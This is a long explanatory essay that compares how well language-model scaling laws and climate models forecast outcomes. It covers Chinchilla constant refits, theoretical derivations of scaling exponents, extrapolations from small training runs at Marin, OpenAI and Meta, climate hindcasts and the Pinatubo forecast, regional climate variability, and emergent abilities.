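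The refit supported the practical advice to use about 20 training tokens per parameter. The published formula implied about 70, although Chinchilla itself used 20 and DeepMind's two other methods also gave about 20. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) reported that, for Gopher's compute, the published formula gave an optimal model size of 40 billion parameters, while a fit to a different collection of text gave 70 billion. The fitting error, rather than the difference in text, probably explains most of that gap, because the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, fitted to DeepMind's own results, give about 72 billion.

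The correction matters more for forecasts of much larger models. For Chinchilla, the old constants give a loss of 1.94 and the new ones give 1.97. For a model with ten times as many parameters and ten times as much training text, which takes a hundred times the compute, the old constants give 1.81 and the new ones give 1.89. The old forecast is slightly below 1.82, the lowest loss the new constants allow for a model of any size.

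Small errors in the exponents also affect how to divide compute between model size and training data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) finds that the best number of tokens per parameter is proportional to compute raised to the power (α − β) ÷ (α + β). A hundredfold increase in compute raises this ratio by about 56% with the published exponents but lowers it by about 11% with the refitted ones.

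### Attempts to derive the laws

The two extra terms in the Chinchilla formula are power laws, so each falls by the same factor every time its input doubles. Several groups have tried to explain why a model's loss behaves this way and what sets the exponent.

The geometric explanation comes from Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*. Suppose we can arrange everything a model has to learn as points in a space with d dimensions, so that nearby points need similar predictions. The model divides this space into small regions and fits a simple straight-line rule in each. If each region has width s, filling the space takes about 1/s^d regions, and the number of parameters grows in proportion. The error inside a region is proportional to s², and the loss depends on the square of the error, so it is proportional to s⁴. Combining these gives

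extra loss ∝ 1/N^(4/d)

In two dimensions, halving the width of the regions takes four times as many parameters and cuts the extra loss to a sixteenth. In 50 dimensions, the same improvement takes about a million billion times as many parameters. This would explain why loss falls slowly but steadily over a wide range of model sizes.

The theory worked well when Sharma and Kaplan trained small networks to imitate other networks whose number of inputs they controlled. It worked less well for language. If the exponent were exactly 4/d, where d is the number of dimensions, an exponent of 0.076 would imply about 53 dimensions, but they measured at least 90. This doesn't refute the theory, which allows larger exponents, but it makes 4/d only a loose lower limit. The Chinchilla exponent of 0.34 is even further from this limit, since it would imply only about 12 dimensions.

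*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) argues that the exponent depends on what limits the model's performance. If a model of fixed size already has plenty of data, more data mainly averages out random quirks of the sample, and the remaining excess loss falls in proportion to 1/D, where D is the size of the dataset, for any kind of data. If the model is much larger than its dataset requires, more data lets it divide the space more finely, and the exponent depends on the data, as in the geometric theory. The same two cases arise when the model grows and the data stay fixed. The paper's experiments showed all four patterns. A forecaster therefore can't assume that an exponent measured under one limit will still hold when a different one applies.

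Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, assume that a model learns many small, separate skills, such as recalling a fact or adding two numbers, and that it learns the most frequently used ones first. If the k-th most frequently used skill is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/k^(α+1), the loss remaining after the model learns n skills is proportional to 1/n^α. If each skill also needs the same number of parameters, the loss is proportional to 1/N^α, where N is the model's number of parameters. The exponent for data is smaller, α/(α + 1), because rare skills appear less often in the training text.

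Researchers tested the theory on an artificial task made of 500 separate puzzles. The network learned each puzzle fairly suddenly, but the average loss fell smoothly, as the theory predicts. The pattern was less clear in real language models, whose predictions of most tokens improved at several model sizes rather than at just one.

The Chinchilla constants allow a rough check on the theory. With α = 0.34, the exponent for data should be about 0.25, reasonably close to the published 0.28. With the refitted α of 0.35, it should be about 0.26, but the refitted value is 0.37 with a standard error of 0.02, so the corrected fit clearly disagrees with the theory. *Effective Frontiers* (2026) reaches an equivalent formula for data by a different route, and its predictions were off by only about 0.015 on average in experiments that varied how common rare items were. The mechanism seems to work when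 the data have the assumed structure, but it is less clear that ordinary text has that structure.

### Progress in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has made the theories easier to test but has not produced agreement. Barkeshli and colleagues trained models on random walks through a network of about 8,000 points with randomly placed links. Neither the network nor the walks contained any power laws, yet the loss followed one as the models and datasets grew. Power laws in the data, which Michaud and colleagues rely on, are therefore not necessary for a scaling law, although they could still cause the scaling laws seen in language models.

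Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, come closest to what physicists did for carbon dioxide. They predict the exponent for data from two properties of the text. One is how quickly the statistical link between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, which they describe as 1/n^β. The other is how much a longer context reduces the uncertainty about the next token. The uncertainty approaches its limit in proportion to 1/n^γ. (This β is not the one in the Chinchilla formula.)

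In a training text of D tokens, chance alone produces apparent links of a size proportional to 1/√D. A model can therefore detect real links only up to the distance at which they become that weak, which is proportional to D^(1/(2β)). More text lets the model make use of longer contexts, and the extra loss falls in proportion to

1/D^(γ/(2β))

For a collection of simple stories, they measured γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88, which gives a predicted exponent of 0.185. For Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent was 0.141. Both predictions agreed, without any adjustment, with the losses of models they trained on those texts.

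This result is impressive, but unlike the forcing formula, the prediction is not fully independent of what it predicts. Counting tokens is enough to measure β, but γ was estimated from the losses of trained models. The theory also gives only the exponent, so a forecaster would need the other constants to calculate a loss. The experiments tested links across a few dozen tokens, while leading models train on trillions of tokens and can take in more than 100,000 at once.

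In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) argue nearly the opposite, that the exponents for model size and data are both about one third, whatever the text. They attribute the data exponent to softmax, the calculation that turns a model's raw scores into probabilities. As a model becomes more confident in its predictions, softmax slows further improvement predictably. They attribute the model-size exponent to two other effects. A wider model has more room to keep its concepts from interfering with each other, and a deeper one averages out more of the errors made in its separate layers.

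The refitted Chinchilla exponents, 0.35 and 0.37, are close to one third. Liu and Gore also derive an exponent of one sixth for compute. A few months earlier, *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) had described this step as apparently missing from the theory. But Liu and Gore present their view as a hypothesis that needs more testing, and much of the evidence is that existing results fit it.

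The two theories give different forecasts. If a developer trains on ten times as much text, an exponent of 0.141 cuts the data term by 28%, while an exponent of one third cuts it by 54%. Liu and Gore suggest that both could be right at different stages, with the text setting the exponent early in training and softmax setting it later. That would reconcile the measurements, but a law fitted to the early stage would then give the wrong forecast for the later one.

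### What theory adds to a fitted curve

Forecasters have no modern record of a climate with 560 parts per million of carbon dioxide. The forcing formula still applies at that concentration, because it depends on how the gas absorbs infrared, which physicists can already measure. The feedback parameter is less certain, but scientists can estimate it in several independent ways and check whether the estimates agree.

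Nobody can yet do the same for a language model a thousand times larger than today's. The Chinchilla formula fits existing runs well, but Barkeshli and colleagues point out that adding a term for model size to a term for data has no strong theoretical basis and conflicts with theory in some simple cases. Other formulas fit about as well. *Skaling* (2026) combines the two terms differently. In one test, its error on the runs furthest from the fitted ones was about a sixth of the Chinchilla formula's, but in another the two errors were nearly equal. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla formula becomes less accurate as the gap in compute between the fitted and predicted runs grows.

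A good theory can also show forecasters where a trend is likely to fail. The simple warming calculation assumes a constant feedback parameter, so climate scientists know to look for changes in clouds or ice that would alter it. Sharma and Kaplan describe similar limits for AI. A power law should end when the model runs short of data or when the loss nears its floor. It could also end if further improvement requires the model to learn finer distinctions that add new dimensions to the problem.

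The theories disagree about one of these limits, the supply of new text, which could matter soon. Liu and Gore argue that the number of training steps limits a model more than the amount of unique text does, so developers who run out of good new text may be able to keep lowering the loss by reusing what they have. Cagnetta and colleagues attribute the improvement to weak links between distant words that only become detectable in a larger sample. Repeating the same sample would not make those links easier to distinguish from chance.

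## How far can small training runs, or one planet's past, be extrapolated?

AI developers can accurately forecast a planned model's loss from much smaller models. In the best-documented case, the forecast was within 0.2% for a model trained with 300 times as much compute as the test runs, and OpenAI reported an accurate forecast for one trained with 10,000 times as much. Climate scientists cannot rerun the Earth's climate, so they test their models on the past century, the last ice age and the cooling after volcanic eruptions. These tests are fewer and harder to interpret, but warming projections stay much closer to conditions that scientists have observed.

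### From small runs to a large one

A developer begins with a recipe: the model's design, the mixture of training text, and rules for adjusting the training settings as models grow. The developer chooses several small amounts of compute and trains a few models with each, some larger with less text and some smaller with more. The developer then fits a scaling law to the lowest loss at each amount of compute and extends it to the planned run.

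Marin, an open research project run by the non-profit Open Athena, publishes each step of its work. Its Delphi models used between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 10²³ operations. One of the small runs trained a model with 6.7 billion parameters on only 7 billion tokens, or about one token per parameter, while the largest run used 24 tokens per parameter. Marin deliberately trains some badly proportioned models because the best size can only be found by trying both larger and smaller ones.

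The largest Delphi model has 25 billion parameters and trained on 600 billion tokens. Marin publicly forecast the model's final loss in advance. The forecast was within 0.2%, according to Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the documentation for the 6.7-billion-parameter model.

Loss falls slowly as compute grows, so a small error in predicted loss corresponds to a much larger error in compute. For a model of this size, the refitted Chinchilla formula implies that loss falls by about 1.2% with each doubling of compute. An error of 0.2% in loss is therefore equivalent to misjudging the compute by about 12%, and an error of 1% is equivalent to misjudging it by about 80%.

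The forecast was still very good. By the same formula, using 300 times as much compute lowers the loss from about 2.38 to 2.02. A forecast of "no change" would have missed by 0.36, while Marin's missed by at most about 0.004, for a skill score of roughly 0.99. These figures are approximate because the formula describes DeepMind's models rather than Marin's. The climate projections had an average skill score of 0.69 on warming per unit of forcing. This is the fairer comparison because it excludes errors in predicting the forcing, and Marin knew how much compute it would use.

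### GPT-4, Llama 3 and later runs

OpenAI made the method widely known with its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on a collection of its own code, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. The report doesn't quantify the error, but in its graph the final loss lies almost exactly on the predicted curve.

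OpenAI also used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. It published a graph for one group, where the forecast was very accurate, and reported that the forecasts for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

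The same report included a task on which the trend reversed. In Hindsight Neglect, a model is told a bet's odds and its result, and must judge whether the bet was worth taking. Among earlier models, larger ones were more likely to judge a bet by its result instead of its odds, so accuracy fell with size. GPT-4 got nearly every question right, although its accuracy would have fallen further if the trend had continued.

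Meta's report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a similar extrapolation. Meta's small runs used up to 10²² operations, and the planned model would use 3.8 × 10²⁵, or 3,800 times as many. From the fitted curve, Meta calculated a size of 402 billion parameters, and it built a model with 405 billion. Meta also predicted the model's score on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, by predicting its loss on the correct answers and converting that loss into a score. The forecast was slightly too low. It did not come entirely from small runs, because Meta used its older Llama 2 models to work out the conversion.

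| Model | What the developer predicted | Compute compared with the test runs | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Loss on OpenAI's code | 10,000 times | Very small on the graph, no figure given |
| GPT-4 | Success on coding problems | 1,000 times | Small, except on the easiest problems |
| Llama 3 405B | ARC Challenge score | 3,800 times | Slightly too low |
| Largest Delphi model | Loss | 300 times | Within 0.2% |

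Marin has since forecast larger runs that use a mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the model processes each token. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) reports that two such models, with 129 billion and 67 billion parameters, finished within 1% of their target losses.

A third model, with 535 billion parameters, finished pretraining on November 5, 2026. The forecast of its performance came from runs 300 times smaller, but will be harder to grade. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) called the forecast a lower bound on performance because the team would keep improving the model during training. The team did change the mixture of text partway through. A better result than predicted could come from those changes, so it would not show that the scaling law was accurate.

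### Why small runs can mislead

Settings that work in a small model can fail in a larger one, even when trials at large sizes have run smoothly. Marin trained a 32-billion-parameter model with mostly the same settings as its 8-billion-parameter model, and the loss repeatedly jumped. The team limited the size of the training steps and skipped the worst ones, but the jumps continued. It then added QK norm, a component that stops some of the model's internal numbers from growing too large. According to the project log, Marin had thought QK norm unnecessary because trials at 22 billion and 70 billion parameters had run without this problem.

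A setting can also be close to failure without affecting the loss. In one of Dial's small models, a measure of how strongly training was pushing on part of the model spiked to about six times its typical value, which looked harmless. When the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, was raised by 20%, the spikes reached 60 times the typical value, and at 40% they reached 700 times. Another shortcut caused no trouble until the team trained a model for much longer. Dial looked for such problems by running many trials and checking plots by eye.

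The best settings also change with size, so developers have to extrapolate them too. Marin's formula lowers the learning rate by 55% when the amount of training text increases tenfold and everything else stays the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) tested several formulas for how loss depends on such settings. All of them improved the predictions, but none fully described the relationship.

Poorly tuned small models can make a forecast too optimistic. Suppose a developer trains five models, each with ten times the compute of the one before, and fits a straight line to the logarithms of loss and compute. The developer then uses the line to forecast the loss of a planned run with 1,000 times the compute of the largest model. The table shows how an error in one measurement affects the forecast.

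| Model whose loss is 1% too high | Effect on the forecast loss |
|---|---|
| Smallest | 0.8% too low |
| Middle | 0.2% too high |
| Largest | 1.2% too high |

If the smallest model is badly tuned, its loss is too high, which makes the fitted line too steep and the forecast for the large model too optimistic.

Extrapolation also depends on the choice of test runs. If every model trains on 20 tokens per parameter, size and data grow together, and the results can't show how much of the improvement came from each. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (Kricheli, Reid and colleagues, 2026) shows that this makes the fitted constants unstable. The resulting forecasts may still be accurate for another 20-to-1 model but inaccurate for a small model trained on far more text.

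Small runs also use too little text to show that it is running out. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* found that training on the same text up to four times was almost as good as training on new text, but that the benefit of further repetition eventually fell to nothing. The Chinchilla formula treats repeated text as new, so it would predict continued improvement.

Even without such problems, forecasts become less reliable the further they extrapolate. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws and found that models close in size to the target generally gave the best predictions. However, repeated runs varied enough that several small models were sometimes more useful than one large one. For success rates on one benchmark, *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) found forecasts reliable only when the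 largest model used to make them had at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. OpenAI's HumanEval forecast succeeded while extrapolating ten times further, which is impressive, but other developers can't count on the same result.

Error ranges can understate how uncertain an extrapolation is. In simulations for *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi found that the usual confidence intervals were too narrow beyond the fitted range. Statisticians calculate these intervals by assuming that the formula is correct, which is the main thing in doubt in an extrapolation.

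### Laboratories choose what to publish

Nobody knows how many forecasts of this kind have failed. OpenAI and Meta published theirs after training had finished, so both could have left out any that missed. AI companies also have a commercial reason to keep results secret. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, says OpenAI hesitated to publish its loss figures because they would show competitors where it stood. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says laboratories rarely share such data, although Anthropic uses loss to forecast a model's strength after pretraining.

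Hausfather and colleagues could search published papers for old climate projections and count the failures, but outsiders can't do this for the leading AI companies' forecasts. Marin's forecasts are better evidence because Marin records them in advance and shows the training live, so a failure would be public. But Marin has only a few results, from fairly small models. Llama 3 405B used 380 times as much compute as Marin's largest Delphi model.

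### Reproducing the past century

Climate scientists can run a model of the Earth many times, but they can compare the results with only one real history. The most obvious test is a hindcast that starts in the 19th century and uses the measured changes in greenhouse gases, aerosols, volcanic activity and the sun.

A model that fails this test has a problem, but passing it is weaker evidence than a successful forecast. This is because, as Hausfather and colleagues note, modellers may have already used the same record to tune the model. Even modellers who never tune directly to past warming know roughly how much there was, and may keep revising a model that gets it wrong until the result improves.

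Two very different models can also reproduce the same past. Because the cooling from aerosols is uncertain, a model that warms too much in response to forcing can still match the temperature record if the forcing it uses is too weak. The example below calculates warming by multiplying the transient climate response by the forcing and dividing by 3.7 watts per square metre, the forcing from doubled CO2.

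| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Transient climate response | 1.5°C | 2.5°C |
| Past forcing, in watts per square metre | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Past warming | 1.0°C | 1.0°C |
| Warming if forcing reaches 5 | 2.0°C | 3.4°C |

We can't tell from the past century which model is right, although their projections differ by 1.4°C. In 2007 the climate scientist Jeffrey Kiehl found that real models with higher climate sensitivity tended to have weaker total forcing, so all the models produced about the right amount of 20th-century warming.

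### The last ice age and comparisons between models

Older climates are a useful check on climate models because modellers seldom tune the models to them. About 21,000 years ago, ice sheets covered much of North America and northern Europe, and the air held about 190 parts per million of carbon dioxide. The IPCC estimates that the Earth was 5°C to 7°C colder than before industrialisation. An assessment led by Steven Sherwood in 2020 put the forcing from lower greenhouse gases, larger ice sheets and more dust at about −8.4 watts per square metre. Dividing the cooling by this forcing and multiplying by 3.7, the approximate forcing from doubled carbon dioxide, gives a climate sensitivity of 2.2°C to 3.1°C.

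This estimate is rough because scientists infer the temperatures from evidence such as the chemistry of shells on the sea floor, the forcing could be off by about 2 watts per square metre, and clouds and ice may respond differently in a cold world. Scientists can still use the ice age to identify bad climate models.

CESM2, a major American climate model, has a climate sensitivity of 5.3°C. Its developers reported in 2019 that this figure was high partly because they had changed the model to reproduce the 20th-century temperature trend. In 2021, Jiang Zhu and colleagues used it to simulate the last ice age. The simulated Earth cooled by more than 11°C, and they concluded that the model's sensitivity was too high. Improving its fit to the past century had evidently helped make its response to carbon dioxide less realistic.

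Climate scientists also compare models from different research groups, as CMIP does. Where the models disagree, the physics or the approximations must be uncertain. Agreement is harder to interpret. The groups share ideas and sometimes code, so 30 models that agree are not 30 independent confirmations.

### The Pinatubo forecast

Occasionally a volcanic eruption comes close to being an experiment on the climate. On June 15, 1991, Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines erupted and sent more than 15 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere. The gas formed a haze of tiny droplets that spread around the world and reflected sunlight. At its peak, the haze reduced the energy reaching the Earth by roughly 3 to 4 watts per square metre, briefly outweighing all the forcing from human activity.

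Hansen and colleagues at NASA used the climate model behind their 1988 scenarios to forecast the effect. They assumed the haze would be nearly twice as thick as the haze from the 1982 eruption of El Chichón in Mexico. In a paper published in January 1992, they predicted that the Earth would cool by about 0.5°C, with the strongest cooling late that year. They warned that a developing El Niño could delay the lowest temperature until 1993, and they expected record warmth to return later in the decade.

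In the second half of 1992, the Earth's surface was roughly 0.5°C cooler than just before the eruption. Temperatures had recovered by about 1995, and 1998 was clearly the warmest year measured until then. El Niño makes it hard to say exactly how much of the cooling came from the volcano, but the forecast was right about the direction, the approximate size and the timing. Someone who had simply extended the warming of the 1980s would have missed the cooling.

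The eruption also tested the water vapour feedback, which should amplify cooling as well as warming. In 2002 Brian Soden and colleagues reported that satellites had measured the expected drying of the air, and that a climate model reproduced the full cooling only if its water vapour could change.

Pinatubo was a weaker test of long-term warming. Most of the haze was gone within about three years, too soon for the deep ocean or the ice sheets to respond much. The NASA model had a climate sensitivity of 4.2°C, well above today's best estimate, so it could predict the cooling after the eruption correctly and still overestimate warming over several decades.

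### How far beyond the evidence does each forecast go?

AI developers can run much better experiments than climate scientists. They can change one setting, train the model again and see the effect, which is impossible with the Earth. They can also work up to a large run in stages, as Marin did by testing its scaling law at 10²¹, 10²² and 10²³ operations. But even many small runs may not reveal a problem that appears only in large ones, and nobody can test a scaling law beyond the largest model yet trained.

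Climate projections extrapolate much less far than forecasts from small training runs. Forcing is now about 2.7 watts per square metre, and the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide is only 1.4 times that. The change in forcing since the last ice age was larger than either. Climate projections also rest on a known mechanism. In AI, a forecast for a model with 1.4 times the compute would be a short extrapolation, although the two cases are not strictly comparable because loss and temperature respond differently to their drivers.

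At the recent growth rate of four to six times a year, the training compute of leading models grows 300-fold in three to four years. A scaling law that held over that range could cover several years of progress if developers kept the same recipe, but they change it. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, reports that Marin's 129-billion-parameter model used a recipe that was 6.7 times as efficient as Delphi's in theory and 3.6 times as efficient in practice.

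Small runs may also be a poor guide to how much a new method will help. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) describes methods that help little or not at all at small scale but help more as compute increases. Developers can test a new recipe and fit a new curve before each large run, but someone forecasting several years ahead has to extrapolate for recipes nobody has invented yet.

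## Does a predictable average make particular effects predictable?

In both fields, a predictable average makes particular effects only partly predictable. Climate scientists can project a region's temperature fairly well, though with wide error ranges, but they do much worse on its winds, rainfall and hottest days. AI developers can forecast a model's pretraining loss to within a fraction of a percent, but in one comparison of 46 tests, fewer than half the scores followed a predictable curve. Climate scientists have the easier problem because the same physics governs a region and the whole planet, whereas nobody knows of a law that connects a model's loss to a particular ability.

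### Forty runs of one climate model

A region's climate depends on how winds and ocean currents move heat and moisture, as well as on how much energy the Earth gains. If southerly winds become more common over one region, that region warms, and another often warms less or cools. These differences largely cancel in the global average, but they still affect the people living in each region.

Deser, Knutti and colleagues (2012), in *Communication of the role of natural variability in future North American climate*, measured how large the differences can be. They ran one climate model 40 times up to 2060, with the same rise in greenhouse gases each time. The runs differed only in the starting state of the atmosphere, taken from different days around the end of 1999, so any later difference between them came from internal variability.

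The table shows how much winters warmed between 2005 and 2060.

| Area | Run with the least warming | Run with the most warming |
|---|---|---|
| All land | 2.1°C | 2.5°C |
| United States, without Alaska and Hawaii | 0.8°C | 3.4°C |
| Seattle | −0.1°C | 4.1°C |
| Phoenix | 0.9°C | 2.7°C |
| Mazatlán, Mexico | 1.0°C | 2.5°C |

Seattle's winters warmed by 4°C in one run and cooled slightly in another, although both had the same greenhouse gas emissions. Rain and snow varied even more. Winter precipitation averaged over all land rose by 6% to 8% in every run, but in the southern half of North America it decreased by 23% in one run and increased by 17% in another.

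Averaging over a larger area doesn't always narrow the range. The range for the United States is wider than for Phoenix or Mazatlán. Averaging works well when the errors in different places are independent, but a shift in the winds can warm most of a continent at once. In the runs where the United States warmed most, other places, such as Canada and China, warmed less, so only averaging over a much larger area removes the effect.

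Deser and colleagues conclude that better models are unlikely to reduce this kind of uncertainty. An engineer choosing the width of Seattle's storm drains probably can't expect an accurate projection and may have to plan for a range. The exact ranges come from a single model, whose natural swings were 15% to 25% too large in parts of North America, but an error of that size doesn't change the conclusion.

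Some regional errors do come from the models. Thunderstorms, ocean eddies and many mountain ranges are smaller than the models' grid boxes. The Max Planck Institute for Meteorology's *Regional climate signals pose new challenges for climate science* notes that mismatches between models and observations are accumulating in the tropics, where small disturbances help to build the large-scale winds, a process current models leave out. If a model puts a belt of storms a few hundred kilometres too far north, its global temperature may hardly change, but its rainfall for a whole country can be wrong.

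### Getting a regional projection from a global one

Regional temperature has one helpful regularity. In most projections, each place warms in a nearly fixed proportion to the whole Earth, so scientists can estimate its warming with a method called pattern scaling:

local change = local factor × global change

The local factors come from climate models. In the latest models, the area north of 80°N warms three to four times as much as the global average, so 2°C of global warming would mean 6°C to 8°C there. The factor is above 1 over land and below 1 over most of the ocean.

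*Origin and Limits of Invariant Warming Patterns in Climate Models* (Giani, Fiore and colleagues, 2024) shows that the factors stay constant if four conditions hold, even though land responds to forcing much faster than the ocean does. Forcing must grow exponentially and keep the same geographical pattern, the feedbacks at each place must stay proportional to the warming there, and heat must spread between regions roughly as it does by diffusion. Most standard scenarios come close to meeting these conditions.

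A simplified example shows why exponential growth matters. Suppose a land area closes 63% of the gap to its eventual temperature in 5 years, an ocean area takes 50 years to do the same, and both would eventually warm by the same amount. The table gives each area's warming at a given time as a share of the warming that the forcing at that time would eventually cause.

| Forcing | Land | Ocean | Ocean warming ÷ land warming |
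|---|---|---|---|
| Grows by 2% a year, at any date | 91% | 50% | 0.55 |
| Jumps once, 5 years later | 63% | 10% | 0.15 |
| Jumps once, 50 years later | 100% | 63% | 0.63 |

With steady exponential growth, the ocean's warming always lags by the same proportion. But after a sudden jump, the land warms first and the ocean slowly catches up, so a factor measured in one decade is wrong for the next.

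The method therefore works less well when the forcing stops growing steadily. *Understanding pattern scaling errors across a range of emissions pathways* (Wells, Jackson and colleagues, 2023) found that differences in timing between local and global warming caused about 20% of the error in high-emissions scenarios. In low-emissions scenarios, these timing differences mattered about as much as differences in the pattern itself. Errors are also larger when the factors are applied to stronger forcing than they were estimated from.

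Aerosols cause a different problem because their effects are strongest near where people emit them. The ARC Centre of Excellence for Climate Extremes, an Australian research group, describes a comparison of pattern scaling with full climate models at 2°C of global warming. The two generally agreed, but pattern scaling gave too little warming for East Asia, probably because the models included a fall in aerosol pollution there. In the Arctic, melting ice changes the local feedbacks, so the scaling factor changes over time.

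According to *The impact of internal variability on benchmarking deep learning climate emulators* (2024), pattern scaling's assumption of a straight-line relationship is relatively accurate for local temperature but less so for local rain. The method also leaves out internal variability, so it can estimate Seattle's average warming across the 40 runs but not the range between them. Still, Giani and colleagues note that more complicated methods have been only slightly more accurate for temperature.

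Pattern scaling quickly reproduces the output of climate models, including their mistakes. Scientists have to compare the models with measurements to find out whether the local factors are right.

### How regional results compare with measurements

*Confronting Earth System Model trends with observations* (Simpson, Shaw and colleagues, 2025) reviews how well climate models reproduce 27 trends. Ten were successes, seven were partial successes, six were clear mismatches and four were uncertain. In the partial successes, the models usually had the right direction but the wrong size. Most of these comparisons are hindcasts, which are an easier test than real forecasts.

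Most of the successes concern heat and moisture over large areas, such as global temperature, Arctic warming, ocean heatwaves, total humidity and the worldwide increase in heavy rain. The mismatches mostly involve winds and ocean patterns. For instance, the winter jet stream over the North Atlantic strengthened more between 1951 and 2020 than in any of the 303 simulations that Blackport and Fyfe (2022) examined in *Climate models fail to capture strengthening wintertime North Atlantic jet*.

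The best-known mismatch is in the tropical Pacific. In most models, the eastern side warmed faster than the western side over the past few decades, but the east actually cooled relative to the west. Only one of 495 simulations had a trend as large as the average of the observational estimates, and only 20 exceeded the lowest estimate. This mismatch matters far beyond the Pacific because temperatures there affect winds and rain around the world. It probably also makes the models overestimate global warming, so regional errors can affect the global average too.

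Several generations of climate models projected more rain in East Africa's main wet season, from March to May. Instead, rainfall in that season declined from the mid-1980s to the early 2000s, and almost no simulation reproduced the decline. A farmer who relied on the projections and planned for wetter seasons would have been wrong for about two decades. The rains have since increased again, and researchers now attribute the decline mainly to slow natural swings in the temperature of the Indian and Pacific Oceans.

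In western Europe, summer heat has increased faster than climate models simulated. Vautard, Cattiaux and colleagues (2023), in *Heat extremes in Western Europe increasing faster than simulated*, found that the temperature of the hottest summer day rose by 3.4°C for each degree of global warming between 1950 and 2022. Only four of 273 simulations had a larger increase. They attributed about 0.8°C of the 3.4°C to changes in the winds, mainly more frequent southerly winds. None of the 170 simulations they checked for this effect had one as large.

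They offer two explanations, with different consequences. If greenhouse gases are changing the winds more than they do in the models, projections of future European heat are too low. If the wind changes are natural and the models' natural swings are too small, the projections may be right on average, but their ranges are too narrow.

Scientists also can't fix the problem by correcting the models' global temperature. *Contribution of large-scale atmospheric circulation and anthropogenic aerosols to recent summer warming* (Douville, Roehrig and Nabat, 2025) points out that the CMIP6 models underestimate recent warming in western Europe but overestimate global warming. Scaling them down to match the global record would make the European error larger.

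Newer work makes the mismatch look less severe but has not settled its cause. *The role of atmospheric circulation changes* (Noest, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) examined 105 runs of two models. A few runs had trends nearly as extreme as the real one, but both models' averages were too low. In a 2025 talk with the same title as the review of the 27 trends, Tiffany Shaw, one of the reviewers, lists two studies from 2024 and 2025 in which models did reproduce the European trend in summer heatwaves. A July 2026 study used hundreds of simulations from nine models and linked Europe's unusually fast summer warming to cleaner air. Fewer aerosols let more sunlight through and also seem to make weather systems stall more often. But greenhouse gases remain the main cause of the warming, as McSweeney (2026) explains in *Factcheck* for the climate website Carbon Brief.

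Lists of mismatches can make regional projections look worse than they are. Simpson and colleagues warn that a mismatch is probably easier to publish than a match, and that anyone who checks enough regions will find some mismatches by chance. They also describe cases in which the measurements were at fault. Extreme winter cold in the northern hemisphere seemed to be increasing, contrary to the models, until researchers accounted for changes in where measurements were available. The European result is less likely than most to be due to chance, because Vautard and colleagues accounted for the number of regions they could have picked and still found a significant mismatch in the hottest days.

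### Sudden abilities in language models

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) observes that a model's loss falls smoothly as developers scale it up, while particular abilities can appear abruptly. The paper suggests that these abilities are harder to predict than loss for the same reason that daily weather is harder to predict than a seasonal average.

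Its clearest example is three-digit addition. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right. A version with 13 billion got 8% right, and the full model, with 175 billion, got 80% right. Similarly, versions of DeepMind's Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, but the full 280-billion-parameter model scored 60%.

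Such a jump hardly affects the loss because each skill is a tiny part of what a model learns. Suppose one token in 1,000 requires arithmetic, and a model's loss on those tokens falls from 3 to zero. The average loss then falls by only 0.003, which is less than the possible error of about 0.004 in Marin's Delphi forecast. An accurate forecast of the loss may therefore not show whether the model can add.

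The comparison with weather is only partly right, because new abilities usually last. Once models are large enough to add, even larger ones usually can too, whereas a warm day is little help in predicting the weather a month later. Forecasters of AI abilities are trying to predict when a lasting change will happen, which is more like predicting when a region's rainfall will shift than predicting a storm.

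*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called such cases emergent abilities and concluded that forecasters can't predict them simply by extrapolating from smaller models. If five small models score close to zero, those scores alone give no reason to expect a sixth, larger model to score 80%.

### Does the scoring create the jumps?

In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford University replied that many of the jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Many tests give a point only if the whole answer is right. If an answer takes ten steps, and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, then

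chance of a correct answer = p¹⁰

| Success on each step | Success on the whole answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

If a task has ten steps, a model might have to get all of them right to succeed. As its accuracy on each step improves from 50% to 70%, its score stays below 3%. When accuracy then improves from 80% to 95%, the score rises from 11% to 60%. The ability seems to appear suddenly, even though accuracy on each step improved steadily.

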